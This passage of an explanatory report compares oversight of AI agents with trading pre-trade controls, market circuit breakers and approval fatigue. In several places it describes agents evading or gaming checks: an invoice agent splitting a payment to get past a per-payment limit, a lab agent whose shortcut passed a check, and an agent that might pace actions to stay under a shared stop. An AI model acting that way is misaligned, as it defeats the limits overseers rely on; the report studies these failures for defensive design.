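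Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while the work is under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept a second objection, that better explanations and logs would help, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much.

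Passi, who also co-wrote that paper, did fieldwork with Singh in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

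Passi and Singh studied specialists who reviewed finished work, not approvers answering prompts. An approver with less expertise and only 30 seconds would have been even less likely to notice the bad method. The case comes from a single laboratory, so it shows how a correct-looking answer can hide a bad method, but not how often this happens.

### Asking for fewer, larger decisions

If people stop paying attention to hundreds of small requests, developers could ask them to approve a few large ones instead. Anthropic has some evidence for this approach. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes all the work together, and the user can compare it with what they asked for.

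People engage more with plans, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not show how many dangerous plans they would catch. The experiment with 1,053 testers does not show this either, because it placed the dangerous command in a permission prompt rather than a plan. Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions.

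Approvers may still not pay attention when requests are fewer and each concerns something serious. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined alerts for very severe drug interactions at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Prescribers received 38,409 of these alerts over two years, about 53 a day across the whole hospital, and overrode 88.2% of them. Some of those overrides were probably justified, because an alert can describe a severe danger and still be wrong about most of the patients it concerns. One combination, of two kinds of blood thinner, produced 44% of the alerts, and prescribers overrode those 92.4% of the time.

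Removing irrelevant alerts seems to help, though perhaps only modestly. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed such alerts. If the company cut false alarms from 2,000 a day to 200 without losing any of the 19 true ones, the share of true alarms would rise from about 1% to nearly 9%. At five minutes per alert, review would take about 18 hours a day instead of 168.

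Grouping alerts without removing any is less useful. Suppose the company presents its 2,019 daily alerts in 20 batches of about 100. If the harmful payments are spread at random, about 60% of the batches contain at least one, so an approver would often have reason to refuse a batch. But the approver still has to search through the same number of invoices to find the bad ones.

A batch does help when it reveals something that an approver couldn't see in the separate requests. Five payments of $9,000 to one vendor, seen together, suggest a split invoice. The biology laboratory had a similar aid for tracking flies' legs. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a researcher could plot both and see at a glance whether one line rose as the other fell. If it didn't, there was an error earlier in the analysis. But the plot could look right even when an error had shifted every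 label by one video frame. A chart of payments by vendor would have the same weakness. It could expose a split invoice in seconds, but a single forged invoice for a normal amount would look like any other payment.

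## Pre-trade limits in automated trading

Trading firms' computers send orders to stock exchanges too fast for a person to approve each one, so the firms run fixed checks, called pre-trade controls, on orders before sending them. Regulators have published unusually detailed accounts of two cases in which such controls let through enormous errors, at Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup in 2022.

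### What the limits measure

A price band rejects an order whose price is too far from a reference, such as the current best price. With a reference of $100 and a band of 5%, the band rejects an order to buy at $106. An order-size limit caps the number of shares in an order, its value, or its size relative to the stock's average daily trading. A capital threshold limits the cumulative exposure of a whole firm or customer.

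Capital thresholds are harder to enforce because some orders have left the firm but have not yet traded. Let P be the value of the positions the firm holds, O the value of its open orders, and C the threshold. The check should allow a new order of value x only if P + O + x ≤ C. Suppose C is $10 million, P is $6 million and O is $3 million. A new order for $2 million fails because it would bring the total to $11 million. A check that ignored open orders would calculate a total of $8 million and allow the order. The ten invoice agents that shared one budget overspent for the same reason, and counting open orders serves the same purpose as the reservation that fixed their overspending.

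A price band works only if its reference price is current. If bad news makes a stock worth 20% less, a narrow band around the old price blocks the orders that would move the price to its new value. Participants at a roundtable told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that a band proposed for round-the-clock trading could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*).

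### What US Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC adopted its main rule on pre-trade controls in November 2010. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. A broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold in the aggregate;
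- orders that exceed price or size limits, either singly or over a short period;
- orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

The rule therefore covers totals as well as single orders, unlike the invoice agent's $10,000 limit, but it doesn't specify amounts. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leaves the figure to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", but says the broker should be able to show why it chose that figure, how the figure meaningfully limits exposure, and how the broker monitors whether it is still appropriate. A broker that uses separate controls at several exchanges has to coordinate them, or it would have the same gap as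 the company with accounts at two banks.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for roughly 10% of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's order router, SMARS, went wrong. SMARS split incoming "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges.

In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders carrying the flag arrived on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

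Power Peg originally had a cumulative limit that counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full. The 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

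Knight had several controls that might have prevented or limited this:

Three systems checked for erroneous orders before they reached SMARS, Knight's order router. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so they passed. The error arose inside SMARS, and Knight had no adequate check after that point.

Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS, its order router, with those entering it. Such a check could have enforced the invariant that the shares traded for a parent order never exceed the number the customer asked for. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not send this information to the router.

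Knight capped an order's limit price at 9.5% from the best quote at the time the order arrived. The cap did not cover orders that Knight received before the market opened and meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders. It would have been a weak defence anyway, because it allowed any number of unwanted trades within the price limit.

The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion of unintended positions, counting shares bought and shares sold short. If the positions grew at an even pace, they grew by nearly $2.5 million a second and would have passed the account's limit in the first second.

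Knight's loss was about 7% of those positions. If an automatic stop had halted trading after ten seconds, the positions would have reached about $25 million, and a 7% loss would have been under $2 million. A stop set at $2 million in positions might have caused false alarms, because the account also briefly held positions from other sources. But Knight could have set the stop at $100 million and still avoided nearly all of the loss.

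Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool when the market opened. The tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff could tell that the firm had broken a limit only if they already knew what it was. When volume was high and the firm most needed the tool, it also ran late and gave inaccurate figures.

Knight's systems had also sent 97 automatic emails before the market opened, all naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

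Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its engineers tried to repair the router while it went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

The price cap may well have been sound, since nothing in the SEC's order indicates that it let through a trade it was meant to stop, but it did not cover this harm. The $2 million limit was a written policy that no check enforced. Knight's own review, done before the SEC's rule took effect, had not separated these problems. Its compliance staff concluded that the firm met the requirements, largely by listing existing controls and confirming that they functioned as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

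In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a Knight trading desk used leftover test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already had the right type of control, which shut them down automatically when they hit a profit-and-loss limit.

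### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's error was a typing mistake, unlike Knight's, which began in software. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how a trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million as the quantity instead of the value. Each unit of the index was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

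The trader confirmed the value using a field that multiplied the quantity by the index price. This should have exposed the mistake, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the 58 million the trader expected.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large British financial firms, reports that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and chose to override. One soft block covered baskets over $100 million. Its message was at the bottom of the list and, because of the same missing data, showed only that the system could not find the basket's value.

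The hard blocks worked as designed:

| What stopped the orders | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard blocks at $2 billion or 200 million shares per item | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The notices do not divide the $248 billion between the two hard blocks. Since the 58 blocked orders triggered 65 hard-block warnings, some orders must have broken both limits.

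After the hard blocks stopped part of the order, a final confirmation box showed the trader the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader cancelled the orders 14 minutes after placing them, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the bank lost $48 million.

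The $2 billion limit applied to each item, so a basket of 349 stocks could total $698 billion. The mistaken basket was smaller, averaging about $1.3 billion per item, and only the larger items hit the limit. A limit on the whole basket would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank had never extended it to the European desk.

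In London, Citigroup also had no hard block that compared orders sent through its trading algorithms with the stock's average daily volume. It applied such a block, set at 95% of that volume, only to orders sent straight to the market. The FCA concluded that this block, too, would have cancelled the entire basket if it had covered the algorithmic orders.

Two teams could have intervened while the shares were selling. The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader found the error after noticing an unexpected position in a risk report, and cancelled the order. The second team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

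The size of the loss also depended on how fast the algorithm traded. It was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, so it sold only about $100 million of shares a minute. By the rough formula for losses before a stop, an algorithm ten times as fast would have sold about $14 billion in the same 14 minutes, unless falling prices had triggered more suspensions.

### Limits that people loosened or switched off

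One of the automatic suspensions halted trading in a stock once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely. The change was reasonable then, because the old setting would have caused many false alarms, but nobody reviewed it until after the error more than two years later. At 15%, the control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that at 5% it would have suspended more and reduced the sales.

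At either setting, the code stopped whatever exceeded the threshold. A test of whether the control worked would have passed every day during those two years, so only someone who asked whether 15% still made sense would have found the problem.

Traders at the bank also changed other limits without the approval its policy required. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in one business changed the maximum size of automated price quotes about 985 times, including 31 increases. The PRA reports that they did not know they needed approval.

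A firm can also disable a control by accident. In January 2021, Citigroup's staff asked for some checks to be removed from its order router because an upstream system already performed them. Because of a software bug, the change also switched off the router's check for duplicate orders and others on volume and price. In May, the router began sending orders for one stock at about 600 a second, and it had generated 1,066,493 by the time staff stopped it. At that rate, the fault lasted about half an hour. The exchange spotted the fault first. Citigroup's monitoring teams had not seen it because the disabled checks sent no alerts.

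Citigroup's failure closely resembles Knight's. In both cases, people changed one part of a router and unknowingly disabled a check elsewhere in it. The fault surfaced only when a particular order arrived, months later at Citigroup and seven years later at Knight. Citigroup tested its trading systems one at a time. In its notice, the PRA criticises the firm for not testing how an order flowed through several of them, since such a test would reveal a gap between two checks.

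### What the fixed limits achieved

Citigroup's controls look better when judged by how much they stopped. Automatic checks held back about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94%, even though the person entering the order had overridden every soft block, the type of warning that can be overridden. The soft blocks therefore stopped nothing, and neither did the people whose job was to watch for such errors.

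Fixed limits did well here because the error was so large, but they offer less protection against an error that could pass for a normal trade. Within two weeks, Citigroup had cut the limit per item from $2 billion to $250 million, added a $4 billion hard block for baskets, and returned the price control to 5%. Even at $250 million per item, a basket of 349 stocks could reach $87 billion, so the basket limit is the tighter constraint on large baskets. But if a trader typed one zero too many and created a $580 million basket instead of a $58 million one, the basket would still pass the $4 billion limit. The $100 million soft block would produce a warning, and the outcome would again depend on whether the trader read it.

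Traders had reasons to ignore such warnings. In November 2020, another trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that turned out to signal a real fault. The trader explained that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with data and price limits. Internal reviews that year found that managers in a related business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks.

A hard limit can also create work that leads to errors. In 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. An exchange rejected both because each was worth more than €20 million. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first half in time for the close. The bank bought 2 million shares it did not want, at a price its own order had pushed up, and lost $2.7 million. Its internal review concluded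 that the software should have been able to split large orders to stay under exchanges' limits. Splitting is also how the invoice agent got $45,000 past a $10,000 limit, although in Citigroup's case there were sensible reasons to trade in smaller pieces and nobody was trying to deceive the exchange.

More recent evidence suggests that most of the remaining problems lie in how firms manage their controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many enforced the controls at their own gateway, where Knight had none, so that orders breaching them could not leave the firm. But at some firms nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for which control, and some compliance staff did not properly understand how the controls worked.

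Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reports that in November 2026 the regulator told wholesale banks to strengthen their trading controls after failures had led to undetected gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions. According to *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives*, a summary by the law firm CMS, firms in these markets reported 170 operational incidents of all kinds in 2025, and outside suppliers were the root cause of 26% of them.

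### How far trading resembles an agent's work

The invoice agent's limit has the same weakness as Citigroup's, since it caps each payment but not the total. Because the company's payments are all in dollars, it can apply the same remedy directly by setting hard limits on each payment, each batch and each day.

Many agent actions have no such common unit. A trading firm can add up a thousand different stocks by value and see roughly how much it could lose. The actions of a coding agent that deletes files, edits settings and sends messages can't be added up this way. A developer can limit the number of deletions, but deleting a temporary file counts the same as deleting the only copy of a customer database. A trading check can also use market prices as an outside standard for what is normal, while an agent's check has no equivalent standard for judging whether a message to a customer is far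 from what it should be.

Mistakes in trading are also unusually easy to reverse. A firm can cancel an order that has not yet traded, and if it has bought shares by mistake, it can sell them again at the market price. That is why Citigroup lost only about 3% of the value of the shares it sold in error, and Knight about 7% of its unwanted positions. If the company pays a forged invoice, it might recover nothing once the money has been moved on. An agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person cannot take it back. For irreversible actions, a cumulative limit has to be low enough that the company can bear losing the whole amount.

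Neither Knight's router nor Citigroup's algorithm searched for a way past its limits, either. When a hard block cancelled 58 of Citigroup's orders, the software did not try to sell the same shares in smaller amounts. An AI agent might, so the 94% that Citigroup's checks held back is weak evidence of how the same checks would perform against one.

Regulators have begun to consider AI agents in trading firms. According to another law firm's summary, Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA, which oversees US brokers, thinks autonomous agents may need new kinds of oversight, including tracking what they do and restricting which systems they can reach. Restricting access works even when an action has no price and can't be undone. For example, a firm can give a coding agent a database login that can't delete records.

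## Circuit breakers in stock markets

A circuit breaker halts all activity for a time once a measured quantity crosses a set level. Unlike the order limits at Knight Capital and Citigroup, it does not test individual orders. Suppose 10,000 investors hear the same bad news and sell shares. Each order is a normal size at a normal price, so it passes the broker's checks, but together the orders could push the market down 7% in minutes. A breaker that measures the fall can stop trading without having to find a fault in any order.

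The drawback of a circuit breaker is that it stops everybody, including investors who want to buy during a crash and whose purchases would help to end it.

### Market-wide halts in the United States

The main US breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, with its value at the previous day's close. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out its three levels:

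| Fall since previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

If the index closed at 5,000, the levels for the next day are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. A central data processor calculates them each morning. Once trading opens at 9:30, it receives a new index value every second. When the index falls to one of these levels, the processor alerts the exchanges, which stop trading all shares and share options. After a 15-minute halt, each share's main exchange runs an auction to find a new price, and trading resumes.

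The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. After the 7% halt, the index can stay down around 7% for the rest of the day without stopping the market again.

### Limit Up-Limit Down

A crash in one share barely moves the index, so a second system covers single securities. The SEC approved Limit Up-Limit Down after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when some shares briefly traded for a penny. It works in five steps:

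1. The system averages the prices of a share's trades over the past five minutes. This average is the reference price, and it changes only when the new figure differs by at least 1%.
2. It sets a band around the reference price. For most large companies' shares the band is 5% either side, and for most others it is 10%, with wider bands for very cheap shares.
3. Exchanges refuse to carry out any trade outside the band.
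4. If the lowest price any seller will accept drops to the bottom of the band, or the highest price any buyer will pay rises to the top, the share enters a "limit state".
5. If the share is still in that state after 15 seconds, its main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then holds an auction.

The 15 seconds give other traders a chance to correct a price that has moved because of one mistaken order.

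Because the band follows the price, it catches sudden falls but not slow ones. If a share drops by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the latest price, and the delay in updating the reference price adds roughly another 1%. The share stays inside its band and could lose a fifth of its value in about 22 minutes without a pause. The market-wide breaker measures from a fixed point, so it also catches slow falls, but it includes overnight price changes in the total.

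### How halts fed on one another in August 2015

On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy led to heavy selling as US markets opened. The S&P 500 fell about 5%, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. But Limit Up-Limit Down halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times that day. Of those halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of just over three each. These products are funds and similar securities that trade like shares and usually follow the value of a basket of other assets.

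Such a fund normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds, because professional traders profit from any gap. When the fund trades below that value, they buy it and sell the shares. That morning, many of the shares had not yet opened or were halted, so traders could not tell what a fund was worth or sell its holdings to cover their risk. Many traders offered worse prices or withdrew. Ordinary sell orders then pushed funds to the bottom of their bands, which led to more halts. Some traders had been using one fund to offset the risk of holding another, and a halt in the first gave them a reason to withdraw from the second.

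The recovery also caused halts. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $98, but it reopens at $80 because few buyers take part in the auction. With a 5% band, it can rise only to $84 before trading stops again. If each auction restarts trading at the price where it stopped, the fund goes through four halts, or 20 minutes without trading, on its way back to $98.

The system was sound, since each halt followed from the written rule. But the policy treated each security as unrelated to the others, much as the invoice agent's $10,000 limit treated five instalments of one invoice as separate payments. Ignoring the connection led to misses in the invoice case and false alarms in August 2015, and each false alarm made others more likely.

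The exchanges later changed the reference price for a security that opens without a trade. The system had used the midpoint of the first quotes, which could be far from any realistic price, and now uses the previous day's close.

### Four halts in March 2020

Before March 2020, the US market-wide circuit breaker had stopped trading on only one day, in October 1997. As the pandemic spread, it did so on four of eight trading days.

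| Date | Time the index reached −7% | Change at the close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −5.2% |

The SEC asked the exchanges to study these events. Their working group, which took advice from large investment and trading firms, concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges promptly stopped trading in all of the roughly 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Second-to-second swings in quoted prices soon shrank to about the level of other turbulent days that spring.

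The figures support the first conclusion better than the second. The working group compared the four days with calmer ones, but nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without a halt. Prices usually swing most just after the market opens, so some of the calm that followed the three early halts would probably have come anyway. The halts also did not end the falls on three of the four days, when the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped.

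On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before the opening auctions for most of the index's shares. Shares that had not yet opened later had more Limit Up-Limit Down pauses than those that had already opened, mostly because their prices were rising. The MWCB Working Group nevertheless advised against preventing halts just after the opening.

The report also shows how hard it is to stop several connected markets at once. S&P 500 futures, which are contracts that settle based on the index's value on a later date, trade on the Chicago exchange CME. CME did not receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and manually stopped trading about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that reached the public record after the halts began.

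CME's rules did not let the futures fall more than 5% overnight, and the futures hit that limit before each of the three early halts. Traders therefore could not use them to see how far shares were likely to drop at the opening. CME has since widened the limit to 7%. It also reopens the futures five minutes before the shares, so that investors have a price to go by.

### The magnet effect

If traders know that a halt is close, some may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares during it. Their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

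*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows how a circuit breaker can make a halt more likely even when every trader is rational. In the model, optimists and pessimists disagree about a share's prospects, and the optimists borrow money to buy more of it. A halt is dangerous for borrowers because the price may be much lower when trading resumes, and they could lose more than they own. As the price nears the threshold for a halt, the optimists sell shares to pay off their debts, but the pessimists will buy only at a lower price. The breaker therefore lowers the price, makes it more volatile and raises the chance of a halt.

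Volatility rises more when pessimists hold a small share of the wealth, presumably because optimists then set the price in normal trading, so it has further to fall. Chen and colleagues also present market evidence that fits the model, but it is hard to interpret because prices tend to swing more during steep falls whether or not they are nearing a circuit breaker's threshold.

The best-known case is from China, which introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016. A 5% move in the main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the rule, and again on 7 January. On 7 January, it reached the 7% limit within about two minutes of reopening, and the market was open for only roughly a quarter of an hour that day. The authorities suspended the breaker the next day.

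The speed of that last fall suggests that investors rushed to sell before the breaker closed the market. The second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, compared with six in the United States, and anyone who had not sold before the market reached it had to wait until the next day. But investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Chinese shares kept falling steeply later in January without the breaker.

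Evidence from a larger number of halts counts against a general magnet effect. It comes from Clapham's study of 3,271 trading interruptions and a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body whose members run circuit breakers and so have an interest in the answer. Clapham's sample is so large that the interruptions can only have come from breakers on single securities, whose halts usually last a few minutes. A trader has much less reason to fear a short pause in one share than losing access to the whole market until the next day. A magnet effect therefore seems most likely when the next halt is both close and long, as it was in China, and probably matters little for short pauses.

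### South Korea's sidecar in 2026

South Korea's stock exchange has kept the same thresholds through a sharp change in conditions. It has full circuit breakers at falls of 8%, 15% and 20%, and a milder brake called a sidecar. On KOSPI, the country's main stock market, a sidecar begins when futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large companies, move at least 5% from the previous day's close and stay there for a minute. The exchange then suspends program trading in the direction of the move for five minutes. Program trading means computer-driven orders for many shares at once, such as those from funds that track an index. Other orders and futures trading continue.

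A sidecar is meant to keep a sudden move in futures from spreading to shares through trading programs. It can happen only once a day, and not in the first five or last 40 minutes of trading (Digital Today, 2026). The current rules date from 2001, according to *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026).

The sidecar used to be rare. Then the market became far more volatile, and the number of activations jumped:

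| Period | KOSPI sidecars |
| --- | --- |
| 2008, during the global financial crisis | 26 |
| 2025 | 3 |
| 2026, to 30 July | 43 |
| 2026, to 23 September | 49 |
| 2026, to 25 November | 62 |

The last figure comes from the Korean news site 이데일리's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026), which reports that the previous 24 years had produced only 60. 이데일리's *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중* (2026) reports at least one more on 4 December.

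Money Today's *Sidecar (futures market circuit breaker) and circuit breaker triggered 83 times* gives the likely reason sidecars became more common. Average daily volatility rose from about 1% in 2025 to 2.88% in the first seven months of 2026, so the 5% threshold fell from about five times an average day's movement to about 1.7 times. In July, when volatility averaged 4.43%, an ordinary day came close to the threshold. The two main markets also had 13 full circuit breakers in those seven months, compared with 16 in all previous years combined.

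One reading is that the rule works and the problem lies in the market, which had many more of the 5% moves that trigger a sidecar. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) quotes the economist Shin Se-don, who calls the sell-off in July an inevitable correction after a long period of overheating. The timing gives this reading some support. There were no sidecars in the first three weeks of September, after the market calmed down, and they returned when large swings did.

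The other reading is that a threshold from 2001 no longer separates emergencies from ordinary days. The columnist 서 (2026), in *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다*, warns that investors may start to treat an alarm that rings every other day as noise. Alert fatigue among people who approve an agent's actions raises the same worry. Critics also point to 28 and 29 July, when prices kept falling after a sidecar until a full circuit breaker stopped the market. That is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether prices would have fallen faster without the sidecar.

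홍 (2026), in *벌써 101번째 사이드카 …‘미장’ 외국인 피리 소리에 ‘춤바람’ 난 ‘국장’*, found that 22 of the first 61 KOSPI sidecars of 2026 began at exactly 9:06 a.m., in effect the earliest time the rules allow. On 24 November, for example, Korean futures had already risen more than 7% overnight after a surge in US technology shares, so the 9:06 sidecar was almost inevitable before the stock market opened. In such cases the rule mostly responds to news from the night before, not to a shock that started in the futures market that morning and might pass in five minutes.

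Lee reports the argument for a magnet effect, in which traders rush to place orders as the futures approach 5%. This can't easily explain the sidecars at 9:06, because the futures had probably passed the threshold before anyone could trade shares on the exchange.

Other changes have weakened the link between the rule and its purpose. By mid-2026, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix made up 59% of the KOSPI 200 by value, and their daily returns moved closely together. If both fall 5% and nothing else changes, the index falls about 3%, so a threshold meant for the whole market now largely depends on two makers of memory chips. Many fast trading algorithms also fall outside the legal definition of program trading, so they can keep trading during a sidecar and prepare for its end. 홍 stresses that nobody has shown that high-speed traders profit from this, but says the exchange has the order records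 to find out.

The exchange had not revised the threshold by 24 November, when The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) still gave it as a 5% move lasting one minute. 박's *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* (2026) reports that in July the exchange rejected calls to abolish the sidecar and said it would improve the system if necessary. Regulators instead tightened the rules on some of the riskiest products. The Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026) requires investors to complete a mock trading session before they buy products that multiply the daily gains and losses of a single share.

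The right new threshold is not obvious. To keep it at five times average daily volatility, the exchange would have to raise it to 14.4%. But the full circuit breaker stops the whole market at a fall of 8%, so a sidecar would almost never trigger before it in a falling market. A higher threshold also makes sense only if the danger comes from moves that are unusual for the period. If a 5% move harms investors just as much in a volatile year as in a quiet one, the old threshold is still right and the country has had more than 60 genuine warnings. The exchange has to decide whether the sidecar is meant to protect against unusual moves or large ones before it can recalibrate the threshold to the new conditions.

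### How US exchanges reset their thresholds

US exchanges set their first market-wide circuit breakers, in 1988, in points on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, so the same threshold became a smaller percentage fall as share prices rose. A fall of 250 points, then about 12%, would trigger the first halt. By October 1997, the exchanges had raised this threshold to 350 points, but that was only about 4.5% of the index. On 27 October, the Dow fell about 7%, and the breakers stopped trading twice, the second time for the rest of the day.

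The exchanges switched to percentages the following year. The thresholds then adjusted to the level of prices, but not to how much prices move, which is what changed in South Korea. In 2012 the exchanges replaced the thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% with today's lower ones and moved from the Dow to the broader S&P 500. After the halts in 2020, the working group considered lowering the first level again, to 5%, but decided against it because of earlier experience with thresholds that were too low.

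Lee reports that the United States also had sidecars, which it introduced in 1988 and dropped in 1999, after the SEC found that halts could make it harder for the market to find the right price.

US exchanges now review their breakers every year instead of waiting for a crisis. The SEC's staff had asked for a review of the market-wide breaker in late 2019, so a group was already meeting when the pandemic began. A 2026 amendment to Limit Up-Limit Down adjusts the policy's numbers and adds price bands for overnight trading, which the original rules did not cover. Stale reference prices become a problem again under this amendment because few people trade at night.

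Reviews do not guarantee good thresholds. Exchanges and trading firms are among the reviewers and have their own interests. The reviewers also have few cases to learn from, because the breaker has stopped the market on five days in more than 30 years. But a yearly review at least makes somebody responsible for asking whether the 7% threshold is still right.

### A shared stop for AI agents

The company that uses agents to pay invoices could build its own circuit breaker. It would add up what the agents pay in an hour and suspend every agent if the total went too high. Like the S&P 500 breaker, it would work without identifying which payment was wrong.

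The stop would have to reach every agent automatically, because CME's delay of about a minute would be too long for agents that make 200,000 payments a day. The company could also test how its agents restart as well as how they stop, as exchanges do with trading. US exchanges must take part in at least two tests of the market-wide breaker each year. The working group also wanted a second, independent calculation of the index in case the first one failed.

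The company would face the same choice of baseline. A fixed limit in dollars would become too low as the business grew, as the Dow's thresholds did, and would stop the agents at the end of every month if most bills were due then. A limit relative to the past week's average payments would adjust, but a fault that increased payments a little each day could raise the limit too. US markets deal with this by using a moving band for each security and a fixed starting point for the whole market.

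Other parts of the circuit breaker design do not carry over to AI agents. A market halt lasts 15 minutes because that may be enough time for buyers to take in the news and return. A software fault does not go away in 15 minutes, so the agents should stay suspended until a person has found the cause. Stopping an agent can also do more harm than stopping trading. An investor whose order is waiting still has the same shares and cash, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. A developer would have to decide in advance where each task can safely stop.

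A stop that covered many companies' agents would be harder still. Exchanges can halt the whole market because trades in listed shares have to go through venues that obey the same rules. Agents act through email, banks, code-hosting sites and thousands of other services, and no single organisation can stop them all. A bank could suspend agents' payments. A model's developer could suspend every agent that runs on its model, but that would also interrupt agents doing urgent and harmless work. There is also no equivalent of the S&P 500 to trigger a stop. Payments can be added up in dollars, but no figure updated every second measures how much harm agents are doing, and a single leaked file would hardly change any total.

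An agent that wants to finish its task also has a reason to slow down and keep each hour's total just below the threshold, in which case the breaker would never fire. Traders usually don't do this, since fear of a halt gives them a reason to hurry, which brings the halt closer.

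## Fraud and money-laundering rules in banking

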